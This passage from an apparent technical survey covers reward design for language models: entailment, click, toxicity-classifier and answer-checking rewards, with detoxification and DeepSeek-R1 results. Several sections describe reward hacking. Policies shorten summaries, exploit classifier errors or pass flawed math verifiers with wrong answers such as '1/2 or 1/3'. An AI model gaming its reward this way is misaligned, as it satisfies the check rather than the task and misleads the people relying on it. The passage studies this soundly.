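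The team used XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary. That sentence often contains details found nowhere else in the article, and earlier research found that only about 20% of the references are fully supported. A ROUGE reward would therefore encourage unsupported details. The entailment reward compares the summary with the article and needs no reference.

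| Training | Supported, by the classifier | Supported, by human raters | ROUGE-1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references | 63.9% | 27.3% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation of supported references only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, weak KL term | 94.7% | 56.6% | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger KL term | 83.2% | 39.0% | 44.8 | 20.1 |

The human ratings, which roughly doubled, are better evidence than the first column of results, because the classifier used in that column also supplied the reward. Raters also found that 78.0% of the summaries captured the important content, up from 61.6%. A fourth method used a phrase before each article to mark its reference as supported or unsupported, then always asked for a supported summary. It reached 71.6% on the classifier's measure. With the same classifier, reinforcement learning gained far more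 than selecting or marking existing summaries, probably because it scores the policy's own mistakes.

Roit and colleagues compared their model's summaries of Reddit posts with those of an earlier model trained on human comparisons of summaries. The entailment classifier accepted 99.4% of their model's summaries and 94.6% of the earlier model's. Their model also scored higher on a separate metric based on question answering, 77.6 to 74.2. People did not rate these summaries, so the comparison measures factual support and gives little evidence of overall quality.

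Some of the improvement came from leaving out details. The team examined 60 cases in which a summary's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. Dropping a doubtful detail is often good editing, but a model with 220 million parameters dropped so much that its summaries were half as long as the references. Under the same settings, summaries from models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters stayed roughly the same length as before training.

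The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% has two likely causes. Raters had to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and the classifier missed some errors. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small invention, usually a name, number, place or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article did not mention it. The classifier accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it drew on facts learned in training. Reinforcement learning cannot remove errors that the classifier accepts, because they do not lower the reward.

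### Predictions from logged clicks

Labels can also come from behaviour that a company records anyway. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's model for rewriting advertisements using a prediction of how often people would click as the reward. Advertisers had long tested several texts for one ad while keeping the image and target audience the same. The team built about 7 million pairs of texts from these records and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as better.

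This is a borderline case of training without preference labels, and Jiang and colleagues place their method between learning from human feedback and learning from verifiable rewards. No one compared two texts, and most people who clicked were presumably just interested in the product. Yet the team turned the clicks into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them, as if a labeller had chosen one text from each pair. They had also tried predicting each ad's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

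The reward model picked the better text of a new pair only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the click records explains part of the shortfall. The team required at least 2,000 views per text. At a 3% click rate, 2,000 views yield about 60 clicks, give or take about 8 by chance, so the recorded winner of a close pair is sometimes the weaker text.

Even this weak signal produced a measurable gain. In a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 advertisers in the United States, those with the new model had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those with a model trained only to imitate examples, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for this increase from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more text variations, which suggests that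 they liked its output.

The policy tended to write long ads, so the team subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward, in addition to the KL penalty. After enough training, the text became repetitive or irrelevant even as the reward kept rising, so the team chose an earlier version of the policy. They made this choice using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human preference labels. The labels were not part of the reward, but they affected which model people received. Clicks were a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

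### Scoring the pretraining data

In all these experiments, the score is used after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to write by imitating a large body of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used scores during pretraining itself, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Despite the title, their scores came from programs. Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled online comments, gave the probability that a sentence was toxic. Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with a network that recognises names, counted items of personal data. The program pycodestyle counted violations of Python's official style guide. The reward was the negative of the toxicity probability, or of the number of items or violations per character.

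Detoxify scores text that people have already written, so no policy can drift toward text it scores unreliably. Some mismatch remains because Detoxify was trained on short comments, so the team split documents into sentences before scoring them. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores.

| Objective | What training does with the scores | Result |
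|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line | Best overall balance of clean text and ability |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest | Clean text, but the largest loss of ability on two of three tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Makes the tokens of low-scoring segments less likely | Strong effect on toxicity, slight effect on personal data and code style |
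| Reward-weighted regression | Imitates each segment with weight exp(R/β) | Slightly cleaner text, clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same after subtracting a predicted score from R | Much the same |

In conditional training, a segment gets the "good" marker if its reward reaches a threshold and the "bad" marker otherwise. The model learns to predict both the markers and the text. To generate text, the program starts with the "good" marker. For the toxicity and personal-data models it also blocks both markers from appearing in the output, according to the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

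The average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Korbak and colleagues attribute the method's success to its use of all the data. The model can still learn grammar and facts from an insulting paragraph, but it learns to associate the insults with the "bad" marker. Filtering removes the paragraph, so the model learns nothing from it. Reward-weighted regression may have had so little effect because it keeps the paragraph without any marker, and with β = 1 it still counts a sentence that is certainly toxic 37% as much as a clean one.

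Other methods beat conditional training on some measures. Filtering produced code with fewer style violations and did better on a test of whether its programs worked. Unlikelihood training was the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. Another language model wrote those prompts over ten rounds, and every model's replies kept getting worse without levelling off.

Conditional training also worked better when it started early. The personal-data score ended at 0.0013 when the team used it throughout, 0.0018 when they used it for only the second half of the data, and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after ordinary pretraining, but left it out because it could not compete with supervised methods. Roit and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better than supervised methods for summaries, but their model was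 almost ninety times as large and their task was narrower, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

The toxicity, privacy and style figures come from the same programs that scored the training data, so they show that the models learned to produce text that scores well on those programs. The tests of language understanding and coding measure how much each method reduced the models' abilities. Korbak and colleagues point to later work on Google's PaLM 2 that obtained good toxicity results with markers on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

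## Reducing toxicity with a classifier as the reward

Language models learn from web pages that contain insults, slurs and threats, and they sometimes write similar text even after a harmless prompt. Several research groups have trained models to avoid this by using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. The main experiments described here date from 2022 and 2023 and used versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that continues a text and was not trained to follow instructions. The figures apply to models of that generation, but anyone who designs such a reward today faces the same choices.

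### The prompts and the two measures

Most of this work uses *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each of four equal ranges of toxicity in a collection of web pages, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. In a test, the language model receives the prompt and writes its own continuation, typically of 20 tokens.

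The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, an online classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017 (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. By that standard, about 22,000 of the prompts were toxic when the dataset appeared.

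For each prompt, the model writes k continuations, usually 25, and the test keeps only the highest score:

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(s₁, …, sₖ)

toxicity probability = share of prompts with max(s₁, …, sₖ) > 0.5

If the continuations of one prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and those of another score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the two maxima are 0.7 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.55 and the toxicity probability is 0.5.

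The Allen Institute for AI describes expected maximum toxicity as a measure of the "worst-case scenario", and the result depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. A model that writes something toxic 5% of the time has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts, but only a 19% chance in 4 attempts. Figures from studies with different values of k are therefore not comparable.

### A reward classifier trained on six tasks

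In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) built their own reward classifier because existing ones had a known tendency to treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as signs of toxicity. Classifiers do this because abusive comments often target minorities.

The team started with BERT, a pretrained network with 110 million parameters, and trained it on six tasks using about 1.8 million labelled comments that Jigsaw had published. The first task was to separate toxic comments from nontoxic ones, and the second was to name the kind of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation that a comment mentioned. The tasks share the BERT network, but each has its own output layer. Presumably, learning to recognise identities separately makes the network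 less likely to confuse them with toxicity. The extra tasks raised the F1 score for detecting toxic comments from 0.77 to 0.89.

Reinforce-Detoxify uses only the classifier's toxicity output as the reward, which is positive for nontoxic text and negative for toxic text. It trains the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using PPO with the self-critical baseline from the captioning work by Rennie and colleagues.

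Like Ziegler and colleagues, Faal and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, in this case 18:

e = KL/18 − 1, limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.1

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

If the divergence reaches 27, KL/18 − 1 is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.1. β then rises by 1%, from its initial value of 0.1 to 0.101. At that rate, it would take about 70 updates to double. The target of 18 is also loose, since it allows a divergence of 0.9 per token over a 20-token continuation. The policy can therefore make each token it writes about 2.5 times as likely as GPT-2 did, on geometric average.

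The team compared the result with three methods that use no reinforcement learning. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues ordinary training on nontoxic text. Plug and play language models (PPLM) use gradients from a toxicity classifier to shift the network's internal activations as it generates text. DExperts changes the probability of each token by comparing a model trained on nontoxic text with one trained on toxic text. Each model generated 20 continuations for each of 2,000 toxic and 2,000 nontoxic prompts.

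| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.234 |
| DAPT | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.139 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.216 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

The improvement over GPT-2 is very large. The margin over the other methods is less certain, because some of them did surprisingly badly here. PPLM made GPT-2 more toxic on nontoxic prompts, and DExperts raised GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts.

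The outputs were graded with Perspective, so the policy could not succeed just by exploiting errors specific to the BERT classifier. The two classifiers may still share errors, because Jigsaw runs Perspective and also supplied the comments used to train the BERT classifier. There was no formal human evaluation of the outputs.

The KL penalty was needed to keep the text readable. Without it, one continuation broke down after its first sentence and then kept repeating "cour", and another repeated "with the relationship" until the end. With the penalty, the text was mostly readable, although several of the published examples turn to office life. After a prompt about a woman who "is full", the trained policy wrote of her "enthusiasm and constructive interest" and of growing another company.

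### Sorting samples by reward

A reward can also serve as a label on training text. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used this idea, which resembles the conditional training of Korbak and colleagues, but applied it to text that the model itself keeps producing. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. The model writes a continuation for every training prompt. Perspective scores each one, with 1 for nontoxic and 0 for toxic, and the program stores it in a pool.
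2. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into five groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token.
3. The model trains on samples from all five quantiles, learning to predict each continuation from the prompt and the quantile's reward token.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best quantile's token in front of each prompt. The program adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

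At test time, the token for the best quantile always precedes the prompt. The quantiles are relative, so the standard for the best one rises during training. In a pool of ten continuations, the best quantile is the top two. If the next round adds ten better ones, it becomes the top four of twenty, and none of the original ten qualifies.

The training objective for a continuation y from quantile k, with reward token rₖ, is

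log p(y | x, rₖ) − β · Σ KL( p₀ ‖ p ), summed over the tokens of y

where p₀ is the original model. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. It averages over the original model's predictions, so it penalises the new model for giving a low probability to tokens that were likely before. The program computes it exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas the usual penalty estimates it from the sampled token alone. Quark needs neither a critic nor a policy gradient.

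Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts and tested it on 10,000 nontoxic ones, generating 25 continuations for each. They also trained a policy with PPO on the same reward. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the length of the text. GeDi, another method without reinforcement learning, reweights each token's probability using a second, smaller language model.

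| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

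Both reward-trained models were far less toxic than the others by this measure, and their text stayed much closer to GPT-2's in perplexity. Quark's lead over PPO was small. It was somewhat larger on prompts for fictional stories, which neither model was trained on, where the toxicity probability was 0.018 for Quark and 0.048 for PPO.

The same pattern appeared when a sentiment classifier provided the reward. After negative prompts, GPT-2 never produced a positive continuation, while PPO did so 43.1% of the time and Quark 46.6%. After neutral prompts, PPO reached 94.1% and Quark 95.0%, with perplexities of 15.2 and 14.5 respectively. In pairwise comparisons of the models trained towards positive text, people rated Quark's text more positive in 16% of cases and PPO's in 6%.

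Human ratings of toxicity were less clear-cut. Raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied on the *RealToxicityPrompts* test, with each rated less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although Lu and colleagues describe Quark as less toxic than every baseline. Raters did prefer Quark to PPO for relevance, by 22% to 14%, and for fluency, by 28% to 18%. They apparently saw no difference in about three quarters of the toxicity comparisons. This is not very surprising, because a single continuation of a harmless prompt is usually harmless whichever model writes it, whereas the automatic measures are based on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

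In further tests, training on low-scoring samples helped keep Quark's text diverse and fluent. Training only on the best quantile lowered expected maximum toxicity on the validation prompts from 0.194 to 0.115, but diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. The model had apparently settled on a narrow set of safe phrases. Removing the KL term did much less damage, raising perplexity only to 13.3. Reinforce-Detoxify collapsed without its KL penalty, so training on all quantiles probably provides some of the same stability in Quark.

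### Rewarding each sentence

Reinforce-Detoxify and Quark both judge a continuation as a whole, so an insult in the second sentence also counts against the first. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, scored the text after every sentence instead. Despite the title, their toxicity reward needs no new human feedback. If P is Perspective's score and y₁ to yⱼ are the sentences so far, the reward for sentence j is

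rⱼ = P(y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − P(y₁, …, yⱼ)

If the running scores after three sentences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, and an empty text scores 0, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. PPO attaches each reward to the last token of its sentence, so the largest penalty falls on the second sentence, where the toxic content is.

The rewards sum to −0.5, the negative of the final score. In any such sum, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total is therefore the whole-text reward, 1 − P(y), minus 1, and both rewards rank complete texts in the same order if later rewards aren't discounted. The cancellation also means that a policy can't gain reward overall by writing an insult and then diluting it. Here, the third sentence regains only 0.1 of the 0.5 already lost.

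Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write up to 48 tokens and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity over 4 samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, but they require more calls to the classifier, one for each sentence. Before training, GPT-2 large scores 0.192 here and 0.527 in the Quark experiments, partly because the maximum here covers 4 samples instead of 25. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, and the team collected human ratings only for a separate question-answering task.

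### Adding a score for meaning

In all these methods, the model continues a prompt, so it can change the subject. Rewriting a toxic comment politely is stricter because the new version must keep the original's point. The reward for this task can be (1 − toxicity) multiplied by a similarity score from a model that compares the meanings of the two texts. Any reinforcement learning algorithm, including GRPO, can use this reward.

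The following invented scores show the difference for three rewrites of "This plan is idiotic and will fail."

| Rewrite | Toxicity | Similarity | GRPO advantage, toxicity alone | GRPO advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This plan is unwise and will fail. | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| Have a nice day. | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.83 | −0.71 |
| This plan is idiotic and will fail. | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

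When the reward measures only toxicity, the irrelevant greeting gets the largest advantage, but when the reward is the product, only the real rewrite gets a positive one. The similarity model adds a new source of error. If it gives a high score to a rewrite that has lost the word "not", training won't teach the policy to keep that word.

GRPO tends to amplify tiny differences in score, which causes another problem once a policy is mostly harmless. If one output has a toxicity score of 0.04 only because it mentions a religion, while the others in its group score 0.02 or 0.03, training makes such mentions rarer. Giving the same reward to every output below a chosen toxicity threshold would avoid this.

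### Lost dialects and identities

Two studies from 2021 measured this kind of loss in methods without reinforcement learning. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 medium. For the methods that change the model's predictions, they measured how well it predicted harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting.

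Crowd workers also rated the detoxified models' text as lower in quality than GPT-2's when the prompt was in African American English. Ratings dropped most for staying on topic. The workers compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods depend on. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities. As a result, text that uses this dialect or mentions those groups is labelled toxic disproportionately often. The team expects other ways of controlling text to inherit the bias if they rely on such labels.

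The formula for the ideal policy gives a rough idea of how strongly a reward could transmit a classifier's bias. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence about a gay man a toxicity score of 0.6 and an equally harmless one about a tall man 0.1. If the reward is 1 minus the score and β is 0.2, training divides the first sentence's probability relative to the second's by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12.

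Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar losses in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Their strictest training filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 on Perspective, which left 22% of the data. The unfiltered model predicted texts about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more so for women. Among the ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for texts about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

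A method can be unfair even if it barely changes prediction loss. Suppose a filter checks a model's finished outputs and accepts each one with probability at least ε. The filter can make a given text at most 1/ε times rarer, so for a text of n tokens, the loss per token rises by at most −(ln ε)/n. If a biased filter makes a 100-token text about a woman 100 times rarer, the model almost stops writing such texts, but their loss per token rises by only about 0.046.

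Faal and colleagues designed their six-task classifier to prevent these losses and tested the trained policy on Wikipedia sentence openings about different groups. The toxicity probability fell from 0.447 to 0.018 for African Americans and from 0.374 to 0.018 for European Americans, which closed the gap between them. It ended higher for Asian Americans, at 0.034. The generated text's perplexity changed little for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religion.

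This result is promising for identity mentions, but much of the problem remains untested. The team did not measure how well the policy predicts text written by or about minorities, as the 2021 studies did, and did not test dialect. They also never trained a policy on a classifier without the five extra tasks, so the comparison shows that those tasks improved the classifier but does not show whether they made the policy fairer.

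### Where the classifier and human raters disagree

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations from each of their models, with at least three raters for each text. On average, models with lower Perspective scores also produced less text that people called toxic, so detoxification worked by human standards as well. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

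The base rate of toxic text may be part of the explanation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises the scores on a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. If a score of 0.75 is accurate there, the odds that a text with that score is toxic are 3 to 1. Where only 1% of texts are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. Successful detoxification makes toxic text rare, so a larger share of the remaining high scores will be wrong.

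Automatic scores and human ratings also disagree about dialect. The unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after prompts in African American English and 0.59 after prompts in White-aligned English. Filtering lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found almost no difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. They rated only 100 samples per setting, so they could have missed a small difference.

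### Training and grading with the same classifier

Lu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used Perspective to compute the reward and to evaluate the trained model. When a policy learns to avoid a harmless word that Perspective scores as toxic, both its reward and its evaluation score improve. Training also doesn't reward the policy for removing insults that Perspective misses, and the evaluation doesn't detect them. Classifiers in general miss much implicit toxicity, such as hateful remarks that a reader recognises only with background knowledge.

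Grading outputs with a second classifier catches some of these errors, so Welbl and colleagues filtered their models' outputs with a BERT classifier and graded them with Perspective. Faal and colleagues also used separate classifiers for the reward and the evaluation. Only human ratings can catch errors that both classifiers share. Human ratings confirmed that training with Quark made GPT-2 less toxic, but not that Quark reduced toxicity more than PPO did on prompts like those used in training.

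Researchers also use Perspective for both training and evaluation outside reinforcement learning. In a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also used its scores to label training data for methods such as DExperts, and then graded the results with Perspective. A bias introduced by filtering data with Perspective can therefore go unnoticed in later tests that also use it.

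### Silent updates and the end of Perspective

Perspective's scores have also changed over time, which makes them less useful for comparing methods. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly, often without an announcement, and gave users no way to select an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used it to rescore the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to nontoxic, and 232 had changed from nontoxic to toxic. The team reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the published counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46%.

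Model rankings changed as well. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compared 37 language models at the time, had scored each model when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs, the share of toxic text changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. For UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, rescoring lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236.

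These shifts affect the Quark comparison because Lu and colleagues scored their own outputs between January and May 2022 but copied the figures for GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT from an earlier paper. Some of the difference between Quark and those models may come from updates to Perspective. An update is unlikely to explain a fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, but it could affect smaller gaps. The comparison with PPO is the safest, because the team trained and tested that policy themselves.

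According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. After that date, nobody outside the company will be able to retrain Quark or Wu and colleagues' policies with the original reward. Researchers could still rebuild the BERT reward of Faal and colleagues, but they could not score the resulting policy with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers against these scores, but the archive can't replace Perspective as a reward because it has no scores for new continuations.

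No existing replacement for Perspective meets all the requirements that Hartmann and colleagues set out. Detoxify, the open classifier that Korbak and colleagues used, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers say it scores swear words as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model without changing its name, which would repeat the problem with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take the definition of harmful content as a written prompt. The prompt can change while the weights stay fixed, so a developer who uses one of these models as a reward has to record the exact prompt and model version. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

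## Comparing an answer with a known solution

A classifier can only estimate toxicity because toxicity has no exact definition, but many mathematics problems have a single correct answer that fits on one line. The most familiar kind of verifier compares the policy's final answer with a stored reference answer, as in the earlier example of the 12 tickets. It checks only the final answer, so the policy can use any method to reach it.

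### How a mathematics verifier works

Take the prompt "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" with the reference answer 1/2. A correct output might end in 1/2, 0.5 or 50%. A typical verifier handles it in four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer. The prompt usually asks the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and a search pattern copies whatever the box contains. Other markers also work, such as the phrase "The answer is" or a pair of tags, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.
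2. It parses the extracted string into a mathematical object. "1/2" becomes a fraction, "0.5" a decimal number, and "50%" the number 50 with a percent sign.
3. It normalises the object. It drops spaces and units, rewrites 0.5 as 5/10 and then 1/2, and replaces the percent sign with a division by 100.
4. It tests equivalence by subtracting the reference answer and simplifying. If the difference is 0, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

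If every step works, all three forms earn a reward of 1. The table shows invented cases in which a step fails.

| End of the output | What a flawed verifier does | Reward | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chance is one half." | Finds no box | 0 | Yes |
| A box with "P(heads) = 1/2" | Parses an equation instead of a number | 0 | Yes |
| A box with "50%" | Deletes the percent sign and compares 50 with 1/2 | 0 | Yes |
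| A box with "0.5%" | Deletes the percent sign and compares 0.5 with 1/2 | 1 | No |
| A box with "1/2 or 1/3" | Parses only the first number | 1 | No |

No single rule for the percent sign suits every problem. Deleting the sign from "50%" works when the question asks for a percentage and the stored answer is 50, but fails for the coin, where the stored answer is 1/2. Dividing by 100 works for the coin but fails when the stored answer is 50. A verifier that accepts a match under either rule gets both cases right, but it also accepts 0.5% for 1/2, which is off by a factor of 100.

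Decimals cause similar trouble. If the reference answer is 1/3, an exact comparison rejects 0.33, while a tolerance of 0.01 accepts 0.33 and also 0.34. Some strings are ambiguous, such as (0, 1), which can be a point or an interval. An output can also equal the reference without doing the task. If the prompt is "Simplify 2/4", a policy that answers 2/4 passes the equivalence test.

A wrong rejection wastes a good output and can also penalize sound reasoning. Suppose a group has four correct outputs, but three end in 1/2 and the fourth ends in 50%, which the verifier rejects. GRPO then gives the fourth a large negative advantage because it is the only output in the group marked wrong. The policy becomes less likely to write percentages, which does little harm, but it also becomes less likely to repeat the sound reasoning that came before the answer.

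The 0/1 reward also ignores how confident the model was. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point to evidence that models trained this way are often overconfident. They describe an existing remedy in which the model states a confidence s between 0 and 1 with its answer, and the reward is

R = m − (s − m)², where m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise

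A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while one with a stated confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty is smallest when its stated confidence equals p. Luo and colleagues instead rank the outputs in a batch by stated confidence and give the highest-ranked ones the largest rewards when right and the largest penalties when wrong. They want to be able to send the model's least confident answers to a person for checking.

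### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers used the correctness of answers to train language models before the method had its current name. Lambert traces it to projects such as STaR and TRICE in 2022 and 2023, and to VinePPO. VinePPO used 0/1 rewards on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

The name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) comes from *Tulu 3*, the November 2024 report on the open model. Lambert, who worked on it, writes that the method was originally going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is broader than "ground truth" because a program can check code or compliance with a formatting instruction even when many different outputs are correct. The Tülu team kept the usual objective for training on human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification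 function. After preference training, they applied the method with PPO to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can check. It improved results on targeted tests such as GSM8K and kept performance on other tasks steady.

OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 brought the method to wide attention. DeepSeek described its work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which appeared in January and was published in *Nature* that September. In the most informative experiment, DeepSeek produced a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, without first training it on example solutions.

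The reward was the sum of two rule-based scores with equal weight. The accuracy reward came from comparing the boxed answer with the reference answer or, for programming problems, from running test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags, separate from the answer. In each step, the policy generated 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift without keeping it close to the original model.

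DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The average share of correct outputs rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several outputs raised accuracy to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a summary from February 2025, gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, so DeepSeek apparently revised the figure later. Both figures are above the average of human contestants.

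The outputs also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with more passages in which the model checked a step or tried another approach. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in these passages. No part of the reward was specifically for any of these changes. An increase in the maximum output length also contributed to the higher score. When DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and output length jumped.

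The reward also didn't measure readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the reasoning used. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples and then added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The added reward made the text easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy in DeepSeek's tests.

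DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final outcomes or individual steps, because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computation and complicated the process. It still used reward models for general requests, where no answer key exists. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, with preferences supplied by DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1 therefore shows that answer checking was enough to produce strong mathematics, but DeepSeek also used preference-based rewards to train the assistant it released.

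### A rule or a model as the verifier

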